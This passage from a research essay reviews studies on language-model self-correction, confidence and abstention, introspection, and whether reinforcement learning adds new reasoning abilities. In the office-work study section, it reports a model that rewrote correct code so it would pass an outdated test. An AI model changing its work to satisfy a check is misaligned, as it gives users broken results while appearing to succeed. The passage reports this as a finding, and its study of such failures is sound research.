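| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some earlier studies that reported large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Random guessing with the same help would do almost as well. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options not yet ruled out would fix half its errors in two more tries and reach about 88%.

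Gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for self-correction. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems over two rounds, they produced nine answers per problem and got 83.0% of the problems right. A majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. But their experiment tests action, and a model with a fairly good signal can still lose accuracy by reviewing its work. Suppose a model's accuracy is a, and a review fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers but spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

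a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). At GPT-4's 95.5% on the maths problems, that ratio is 21. GPT-4 would have lost accuracy even if it had fixed half its errors and spoiled only 3% of its right answers. So the better a model already is, the better its discrimination has to be for a review to help.

The wording of the request also affected how many correct answers the models changed to wrong ones. On 200 maths questions, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% (seven fewer correct answers) when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% (one fewer) when it was asked to verify the answer.

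### The same error from another source

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it fails to use that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's reply already begins by saying that the answer is 3, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to fix it.

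Tsui defines the *blind spot* as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on errors in the user's message. A model that recovers from 28% of the errors in its own reply and 80% of those in the user's message has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on errors in work ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

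Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The next table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own reply, averaged over three sets of problems. The two Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning, and the other rows compare a model with its reasoning version.

| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, plus "Wait" | Reasoning |
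|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and often began correcting themselves, unprompted, with a word like "Wait". Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In collections commonly used to train chat models, the median number of words like "wait", "but" and "however" was zero. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers tend to leave out their false starts. Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer also rewards a chain of thought that goes wrong and recovers.

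To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that a reasoning model had written. The blind spot fell by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors. We would expect this kind of transfer if control consists of general habits of checking, as Herd argues, and it is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's flowchart. The result comes from a single small model, though, and many of the examples involved working through multiple-choice options and rejecting the wrong ones, which is useful practice for other subjects too.

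Huang's experiment exposes a weakness in the benchmark. All the planted answers are wrong, so a model that treated everything it wrote as wrong would score very well. "Wait" may make a model more likely to change its answer without making it better at identifying which answers need changing.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and these are the errors they could have corrected in their own output. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, so for real mistakes a lack of knowledge could matter far more than the blind spot.

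### Knowing when not to answer

A model can also act on doubt by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. They used the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer in the first round as the signal of its confidence, and also asked the model to state its confidence. This let them test the signal, the stated confidence and the decision to abstain together.

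In a first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor, including the question's difficulty and topic.

The model still left much of the information in its confidence unused. Kumaran and colleagues report a discrimination score of 0.90 for GPT-4o. If its confidence followed one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, it could have answered only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident and been right on more than 90% of them. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it warned that some questions might have no correct answer when they all did.

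To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that distinguished its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they steered it strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when they steered it strongly towards high confidence. This is good evidence that the pattern affects the decision to abstain. However, the pattern probably includes some inclination to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the model's best answer and the option to abstain.

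In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it still abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the most effective one. With 13 of the 20, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. The researchers also left out a Llama model that had abstained on only 4% of questions. Using confidence to decide when to answer is therefore less general than the results from the four remaining models suggest.

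The models' stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than their probabilities did, as Hou and colleagues also found. But it helped to predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for those probabilities.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models only by what they do, not by their self-reports, as psychologists do with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions, then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The team does best if the model keeps the questions it is likely to get right.

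Most recent models did use their confidence, but only weakly. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as length and topic, a model's choice to answer never correlated above 0.3 with whether it had earlier got the question right. A more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities reached nearly 0.5. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models often relied on misleading cues instead. For example, several passed on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them.

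In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In a comparison version, Ackerman said instead that the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Random guessing and other simple strategies could not explain the changes made by three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o.

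Both abilities were stronger in newer and larger models, with no obvious jump. Ackerman still suggests that they differ in kind from human abilities, partly because the models were most likely to change an answer when they had initially been unsure of it. People who could work out their earlier answer should find it easiest to avoid when they had been sure of it. This is a sensible guess, but Ackerman did not test any people, so it is weak evidence of a gap between models and humans.

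### Can a model report its internal state?

When a model says that it is unsure, it may just be repeating what people say in similar situations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports can depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a Claude model. He then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Because the planted concept is not an error, the experiment does not directly test whether models notice their own errors.

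Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It had to do so before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. The injected patterns also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models, more capable ones were not reliably better.

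Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to noticing a mistake. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the activity pattern for "bread" earlier, the model accepted the word as intended. It was evidently using a trace of its earlier activity to decide whether the word was its own. This could help a model catch slips, but not ordinary wrong answers, which it did intend to give.

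Models trained only to predict text showed no net success at detecting injected concepts. Later training might create the ability, or it might teach models to use something already there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) favours the second possibility and cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. The paper also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald on a less impressive explanation, that the injected pattern makes the text seem unusual to the model, which then reports only that something is odd.

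### Self-monitoring in written reasoning

Chains of thought show how often models report doubts unprompted. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) labelled 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking steps and backtracking, in about 192,000 traces from 18 models. They also recorded 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud as they worked on 30 problems that 15 of the models attempted too.

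The models used every element that people used, but their failures were harder to see. People spent 17% of their reasoning on managing and monitoring it when they got the answer right and 25% when they got it wrong, and some said outright that they were bad at this type of problem. For the models, this share did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The models did check their steps less in incorrect traces, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.79 in correct ones on a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length. They also backtracked less in incorrect traces, scoring 0.13 compared with 0.34, while people backtracked about equally often whether they were right or wrong.

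This looks like a real difference in reporting, at least for the open models in the study. A model can be uncertain without writing it down, so the difference doesn't show that the models lacked a signal of uncertainty. The direction of causation is also unclear, because the models may have got more answers right by checking more. People thinking aloud leave out steps that have become automatic, so the two kinds of trace are not fully comparable.

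Li and colleagues then turned the order of steps in successful traces into instructions. For a dilemma, the model is instructed to identify the conflicting positions, generate ways to resolve them, and follow each one to its consequences. The instructions improved the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but they made weaker models less accurate. The Decoder reported on an earlier version of the study, in which Qwen3-32B was among the models that gained, and two small models, Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, lost up to 70% of their accuracy on some well-defined tasks.

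The instructions supply a plan, so they test whether the model can carry it out. Strong models seem able to follow a good procedure that they don't choose for themselves, as Claude 3.7 did with the sliding puzzle after a question about the algorithm. For weak models, the instructions may be one more thing to keep track of. The size of the gain on dilemmas is uncertain because such problems have no agreed answers. The study had GPT-4.1 judge each response to them against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the improvement could come from answering more like Claude.

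### A new ability, or better use of an old one?

For errors that are easy to spot, the evidence suggests that models improve by making better use of an ability they already had. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, yet its probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, and it used them, though imperfectly, to decide when to abstain. Non-reasoning models could correct a planted error when it came from someone else, but they rarely corrected it in their own replies until one extra word got most of them to do so. Training models to use this ability more often can raise scores sharply, from 4.5% to 89.4% for Qwen3-32B, without giving them a new way to detect errors.

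The same may not be true of harder errors, because checking can create a signal that wasn't there before. If a model works out a sum again by another method, it can compare the two answers, even if nothing inside it had marked the first as wrong. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones using its internal activity just before it answered. They scored only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 they got from its probabilities, so on those questions, at least, Gemma had no strong hidden signal of whether its answer would be right.

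Recall of obscure facts reveals little about reasoning, though, because working through a question again seldom helps anyone remember a name. The natural reasoning errors that Tsui's models missed, even when a user presented them, are more informative. If newer models catch many of these errors, and the older models' internal activity shows no sign of them, then the newer models have learned to detect something the older ones did not represent. That would be much stronger evidence of a change in kind than their success with "Wait".

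## What changed inside the models?

Training a model to reason may give it new ways of thinking or teach it when to use the ones it already has. The results with "Wait" suggest the second, at least for easy errors, but they come only from what models write. For more direct evidence, researchers compare a reasoning model with its *base model*, the same network when it had been trained only to predict text. They test whether the base model already has the reasoning model's abilities, either by changing its internal activity or by letting it try each problem many times.

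### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. The base model writes every word, while the reasoning model selects what kind of step should come next based on the text so far.

To build the hybrid, the researchers took chains of thought from reasoning models and grouped the sentences by the internal activity behind them. Ten to twenty groups captured the range reasonably well, with steps such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. For each group, they searched for a pattern of activity that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model wrote at such a point. Adding such a pattern to a model's activity is called *steering*. When the two models would continue differently, the software steers the base model with the pattern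 for the step the reasoning model would take.

The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap the hybrid closes. On one set of competition maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%, and their hybrid scored 81.8%, so it closed about 60% of the gap. The table averages their results by type of training. *Distilled* models learn by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought.

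| Training of the reasoning model | Gap closed, school maths | Gap closed, competition maths | Gap closed, second competition set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (four models) | 84% | 72% | 74% |
| Distillation (four models) | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| Distillation-style training, then reinforcement learning (one model) | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the models in the first row. For two of these models, they tested which parts of the method mattered. The full method closed about 77% of the gap, but steering towards a randomly chosen kind of step closed 20% to 28%, and adding random patterns made the base model worse.

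Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to take steps that the base model could already take. Distillation may also change the steps themselves, although Venhoff and colleagues accept that their method may just be bad at finding what distilled models learned. The method is sensitive to details. An earlier version of the paper reported that steering closed 82% of the gap for the largest distilled model on school maths, while the later version reports 32%. In the earlier version the base model scored 92.6%, so the gap was only about two points.

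Steering also left a lot unexplained on harder problems. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, it closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on competition maths. The rest of the gap could come from new skills or from imprecise steering. The hybrid also needs a reasoning model running beside it to supply the timing.

### What a model can do in many attempts

A base model may also have an ability that it rarely shows. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

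1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60% of the problems every time and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

Training has made this imaginary model twelve times better at answering on the first try, but it can no longer solve some problems at all.

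Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

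The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. When the researchers read its reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers. The distilled model the researchers examined, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

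Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They took 29 school maths problems that a base model got wrong in its default answer and got right after training. Sampling from the base model solved 23.5% of them with one attempt, 60% with four, 91% with sixteen and all of them with 64. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of sampling answers from a base model, without further training, nearly matches reinforcement learning on the kind of problem used in that training.

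These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning taught the models much new mathematics. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it improved cognitive control, because pass@k doesn't test whether a model can select the right answer from its own attempts. If a base model writes 64 answers and only one is right, the model cannot identify that answer, but the answer key does.

A model can also score a high pass@k with an ability too weak to be useful. For example, a model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

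### Can reinforcement learning add something new?

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues chose puzzles that the starting model could not solve. They adapted Manufactoria, a game where players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape. Their version used a new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. On one family of these puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 problems, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

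Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never solved a puzzle and so never received a reward. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each check that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and by the end it solved all the test problems. All-or-nothing scoring may have made the rise more abrupt, but the model did learn to write programs that it had been practically unable to write before.

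The new skill transferred only partly to other problems. In a separate set of tasks, models learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of skills they had learned separately, but badly on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognizing that a certain starting position makes the motion repeat.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on how developers train the model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studied RLVR, reinforcement learning in which a program can verify the answers. It found that some problems a model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. This result alone could be luck. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem per attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of solving the problem in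 the next 256, even without further training. The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because training only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while training on problems it already got right could lower it.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Reinforcement learning straight after text prediction improved both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion weights, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper calls the early phase an expansion of what the model can do but also describes the patterns that emerged as "dormant", which sounds more like recruiting old skills than creating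 new ones.

Some recent work is still sceptical. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. This is compatible with Sun's result only if reinforcement learning with partial credit does not count as ordinary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a new example in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores would correspond to solving 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

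Small numbers also weaken the best-known claim about agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information. Some questions required a second search that depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the original could not and failed one that the original had solved. The researchers call this a real expansion of ability. But on maths problems, which were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three, so results can shift by a few problems even on tasks it was not trained for. The researchers attribute the improvement in search to a shift towards the better of the model's existing strategies.

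### Habits that have to come first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally, so the model's initial behavior should matter. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

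Two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, started out equally bad at the game. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen got about 60% right and Llama about 30%. The researchers traced the difference to four behaviours that Qwen showed from the start and Llama mostly lacked:

- *verification*, or checking intermediate results
- *backtracking*, or giving up an approach that is failing
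- *subgoal setting*, or breaking the problem into steps
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target

Verification and backtracking belong to self-monitoring, and subgoal setting and backward chaining to planning.

They then trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer. Training on chains of thought padded with meaningless placeholders left its score at about 30% to 35%, so longer chains of thought did not help without the behaviours. Further training on web pages about mathematics, chosen because they showed the same behaviours, also worked.

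This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers changed the models' habits and observed the result, rather than only noting that better models backtrack more. The experiment covers only small models and one game, but it supports Herd's view that much of control consists of learned habits. It also suggests why reasoning ability can seem to arrive suddenly, since two models with nearly the same scores can respond very differently to the same training if one already has the habit of checking. Size alone did not reliably produce these habits, and even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked.

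### Is knowing when to use a skill the same as control?

In Miller and Cohen's account, cognitive control consists of selecting among existing skills, which Claude 3.7 failed to do with Sotala's sliding puzzle. Teaching a model when to use old skills would therefore improve its control, even if it added no knowledge. People who say that reinforcement learning "only" does this usually mean to play down the achievement, which is fair as a point about knowledge but mostly wrong about control.

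So a model could change in kind without gaining any new skills, if it acquired a new process for choosing among the skills it had. It is much less clear that this happened. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective chains of thought among the base model's own samples, so it sometimes chose the right steps even without reinforcement learning. Training may just have made it do so more often. In the Stroop formula, a stronger goal can raise accuracy sharply with no change in mechanism, and reinforcement learning could have had a similar effect.

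It also matters whether the timing depends on the user's goal. A model that has learned to write "Wait" after every calculation has a useful habit, but it would do the same whether the user wanted an exact answer or a rough guess. A model with fuller control would check more carefully when the user wanted an exact answer. Venhoff's experiment shows that the choice of step matters and that its timing usually does, but not whether either depends on the goal in the reasoning model. A more direct test would give a base model and a reasoning model the same half-finished solution with different goals, then compare their internal signals for checking.

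### What researchers have seen inside

Du and colleagues followed the internal activity of a small Qwen model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning on maths. The changes were small and gradual, as in the modular-addition network, and concentrated near the output. The patterns that grew stronger mostly related to layout, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula.

When the researchers steered the original model with these patterns, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. But the share that were correct in any format changed only modestly, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read. Another 2,000 steps of training did improve the reasoning itself, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0%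 to 40.8%.

This is a good reason to be cautious about early gains from reinforcement learning, but I would not apply it to the largest reasoning models, which train for far longer.

The main measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts reasoning, so they could miss changes in how it manages a long chain of thought.

Some planning seems to need no training in long reasoning. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a reasoning model, as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had evidently chosen the earlier words to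 fit a planned ending, although the plan covered only one line of verse.

The suppression makes this convincing, because finding "rabbit" in the model's activity would not by itself have shown that the model used it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about what the presence of information in a network can prove in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such research. Yue's finding that base models assign high probability to the trained models' answers is also a correlation, and so is weaker evidence. Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that a pattern can produce a behaviour, but the model may normally produce that behaviour in some other way.

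### From office work to software

If training strengthens control in general, it should also improve performance on work very different from the training tasks. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report such an improvement in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. At Surge AI, they trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on office tasks held back from training, and from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on fixing problems in real software projects.

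The researchers attribute the gain to what they call goal-directed execution, which means choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of the relevant facts, holding on to the larger goal during detailed work, and checking the result. In one software task, the original model wrote correct code but then changed it to pass an outdated test. The trained model kept the correct version, which is close to a textbook case of goal maintenance.

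Some of the changes also appeared across all 731 software tasks. The share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the model spent less of its time rereading. The researchers had no such measure of how well the model kept track of the larger goal, so the evidence for that comes from individual cases.

Those cases all come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. SWE-Bench Pro had 77 such tasks. The trained model's gain of 5.8 points on 731 tasks is a net gain of only about 42 tasks, so it must have failed around 35 that the original passed. Nobody examined those failures, and in some of them the trained model may have lost track of a goal that the original kept.

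The cause is also uncertain because, before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful office runs by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It could have picked up Kimi's general way of working, including its habit of running tests, and comparing the first and last versions can't separate this from the effect of reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues call their causal explanation a hypothesis, and the study covers one model and one training run. Even so, the transfer favours the learned-habits view, as it did in Tsui's experiment.

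### Must engineers build control around the model?

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Beyond Scaling*. They compare today's models to patients with prefrontal damage. They argue that more training on text will not make models better at carrying out plans, and that executive control "must be explicitly engineered" in the software around the model. That software would break down goals, manage memory and check for conflicts and errors. Patel's team also wants to build in control, but within the network's architecture.

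The comparison with patients describes the problem well but gives little support for the proposed remedy. It shows that knowledge and control are separable in people, which leaves open whether a single network can learn both. The office-work study counts against the stronger claim that it cannot, because only the model's weights changed while the software around it stayed the same. Gandhi's results also count against that claim, since a few learned habits made up for much of what Llama lacked.

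The paper mainly argues that personal agents should run on users' own devices, and its case is stronger for the small models that fit on a phone. It says that large models are often big enough to compensate for their own errors, whereas small ones need a separate part of the system to catch them. That makes external control a sensible remedy for a weak model. The paper also concedes that large models can correct themselves to some extent without it.

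## Which evaluations could tell a gap from a trend?

The office-work study could have separated the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning by testing the model between the two stages. Much of the evidence on cognitive control also can't distinguish a qualitative gap from a steady trend, because either would have produced roughly the scores that researchers saw. In a better test, a gap and a trend would produce different results, and researchers would write down both predictions beforehand.

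### Six tests

| Test | Result that favours a difference in kind | Result that favours a difference in degree |
|---|---|---|
| Make a task longer without making any step harder | Models get worse at each step as the task goes on, people don't, and new models decline as steeply as old ones | The decline shrinks steadily from one generation to the next, towards the human one |
| Rewrite familiar tasks with the same logic | Older models fail the rewritten tasks and newer ones hardly notice the change | The loss from rewriting shrinks a little with each generation |
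| Switch written reasoning and tools on and off at equal cost | Reasoning solves problems that any number of direct answers get wrong | Direct answers catch up when they get the same budget |
| Train one component of control and test the others | The benefit stays with the trained task in models but spreads in people | The benefit spreads about as far in models as in people |
| Disable a proposed mechanism | The newer model falls to the older one's level, and the older one is unaffected | Both models get worse in the same way |
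| Forecast later models from earlier ones | A curve with a break forecasts better | A smooth curve forecasts at least as well |

To vary only length, researchers need steps that are all equally hard, like the additions in Sinha and colleagues' running total. They would give the same task to people and to several generations of models, then compare accuracy at each step among runs with no earlier mistakes. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini models could recognise, reverse or sort sequences of 2 to 1,600 items. The standard human versions stop at eight or nine. But the models only had to pick the right sequence from four options, and no people took the long versions. The main weakness of any such test is that other things change with length, since a longer task gives a model more text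 to search and a person is bored by the two-thousandth addition.

Researchers using rewritten tasks would write the new versions after all the models had finished training. They would also give both versions to people, because a lower score may only mean that the new wording is harder to read, as with the renamed planning problems. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 39 algebra problems about balanced scales in two forms, one in words and one in pictures, with the same underlying equations. Successive Gemini models came close to mastering the worded version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. The team suspects that the models' architecture is biased towards language, but accepts that a shortage of visual training could also explain the difference. Giving the models an accurate description of each picture would show how much of their difficulty came from perceiving the pictures.

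When researchers compare a model with and without written reasoning, both versions should be able to use the same amount of compute. If one chain of thought uses as much compute as 101 direct answers, it should be compared with a majority vote among 101 direct answers. A vote removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones. If the model gives the same tempting wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. If the model gets such questions right with reasoning, the reasoning does something that more direct answers can't. However, developers may never have trained the model to work without reasoning, which would exaggerate the difference. Tools need a separate comparison, as on the Stroop task.

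To see whether gains carry over to other tasks, researchers could train one copy of a model on long Stroop lists and another on something unrelated, then test both on switching rules or on the flanker task. They would also need to test items without conflict, because training often makes a model better at taking tests in general. If accuracy rises by 20 points on conflicting flanker items and by 15 on matching ones, only the 5-point difference suggests better control. This subtraction fails when accuracy on matching items is already near 100% and can't rise much further. The experiment also needs human learners for comparison, because people often fail to carry skills over too.

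Researchers can test a mechanism by disabling it, as Hu did in the study of conflict adaptation. To test for a gap, they could disable the mechanism in an older and a newer model from the same family, and disable unrelated features for comparison. But a network can have several ways to reach the same answer, so a model may still reach it without a mechanism it normally uses. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models because they don't have the weights.

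Researchers can test forecasts without a new experiment by scoring METR's two January doubling times, 196 days and 89 days, on later models. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the slower rate predicts a horizon of 6.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the faster one predicts 9.4. Which prediction is closer depends on the choice of tasks, since the measured horizon was 12 hours on the full suite and 7.2 without the publicly solved tasks. For September, the two rates predict 14 and 48 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours, which clearly favours the faster rate, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The test is fair because both curves came before the models they predict. It can't explain why the rate changed, and an analyst who chooses the date of a break after seeing all the data will nearly always find one.

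### Signs of a new stage

Psychologists have had the same argument about children. Jean Piaget held that thinking develops in stages. In one of his tests, an experimenter rolls a ball of clay into a sausage, and younger children, unlike older ones, think its weight has changed. *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of gradual causes with sudden effects, to work out how to tell a real stage from fast but continuous learning.

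Its best-known model relates a behaviour z to a cause x and a second quantity y:

z³ − yz = x

If y is −3, every x gives a single z, and z changes smoothly. If y is 3, there are two stable values of z whenever x is between −2 and 2. As x rises from −3, z rises gradually to −1, then jumps to 2 when x passes 2. When x falls again, z stays high until x passes −2, then drops from 1 to −2. When y is 3, no stable value of z lies between −1 and 1.

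The theory gives eight signs of a transition, and this example contains four of them. Scores fall into two clusters, the region between them is empty, the change is a sudden jump, and where the jump happens depends on the direction of change (*hysteresis*). The fifth sign is that nearly identical starting points may end up far apart. The other three are the most useful for forecasting because they can appear before the jump: small disturbances have larger effects, recovery from them takes longer, and behaviour becomes more variable.

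Two clusters of scores are weak evidence of a gap on their own. Van der Maas and Molenaar cite a study by Bentler of 560 children aged four to eight, most of whom scored either low or high on tests like the one with the clay. But fast, continuous learning would also leave few children in the middle at any one time. Van der Maas and Molenaar therefore look for several signs together. They make an exception for hysteresis, because some systems switch as soon as a better state is available and so show little of it. Researchers also can't test for hysteresis using age, because age can't be reversed.

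Networks are more convenient subjects, because researchers can train hundreds of copies and save each one at many points, called *checkpoints*.

| Sign | Test on checkpoints and random seeds | With a handful of commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, empty middle | Train many copies with different seeds and see how their scores are distributed | Impossible, since outsiders see one finished version of each model |
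| Sudden jump | Score checkpoints saved at short intervals | Weak, since releases are far apart and several causes change at once |
| Hysteresis | Raise the share of relevant training data, lower it again, and compare where the scores change | Impossible without control of training |
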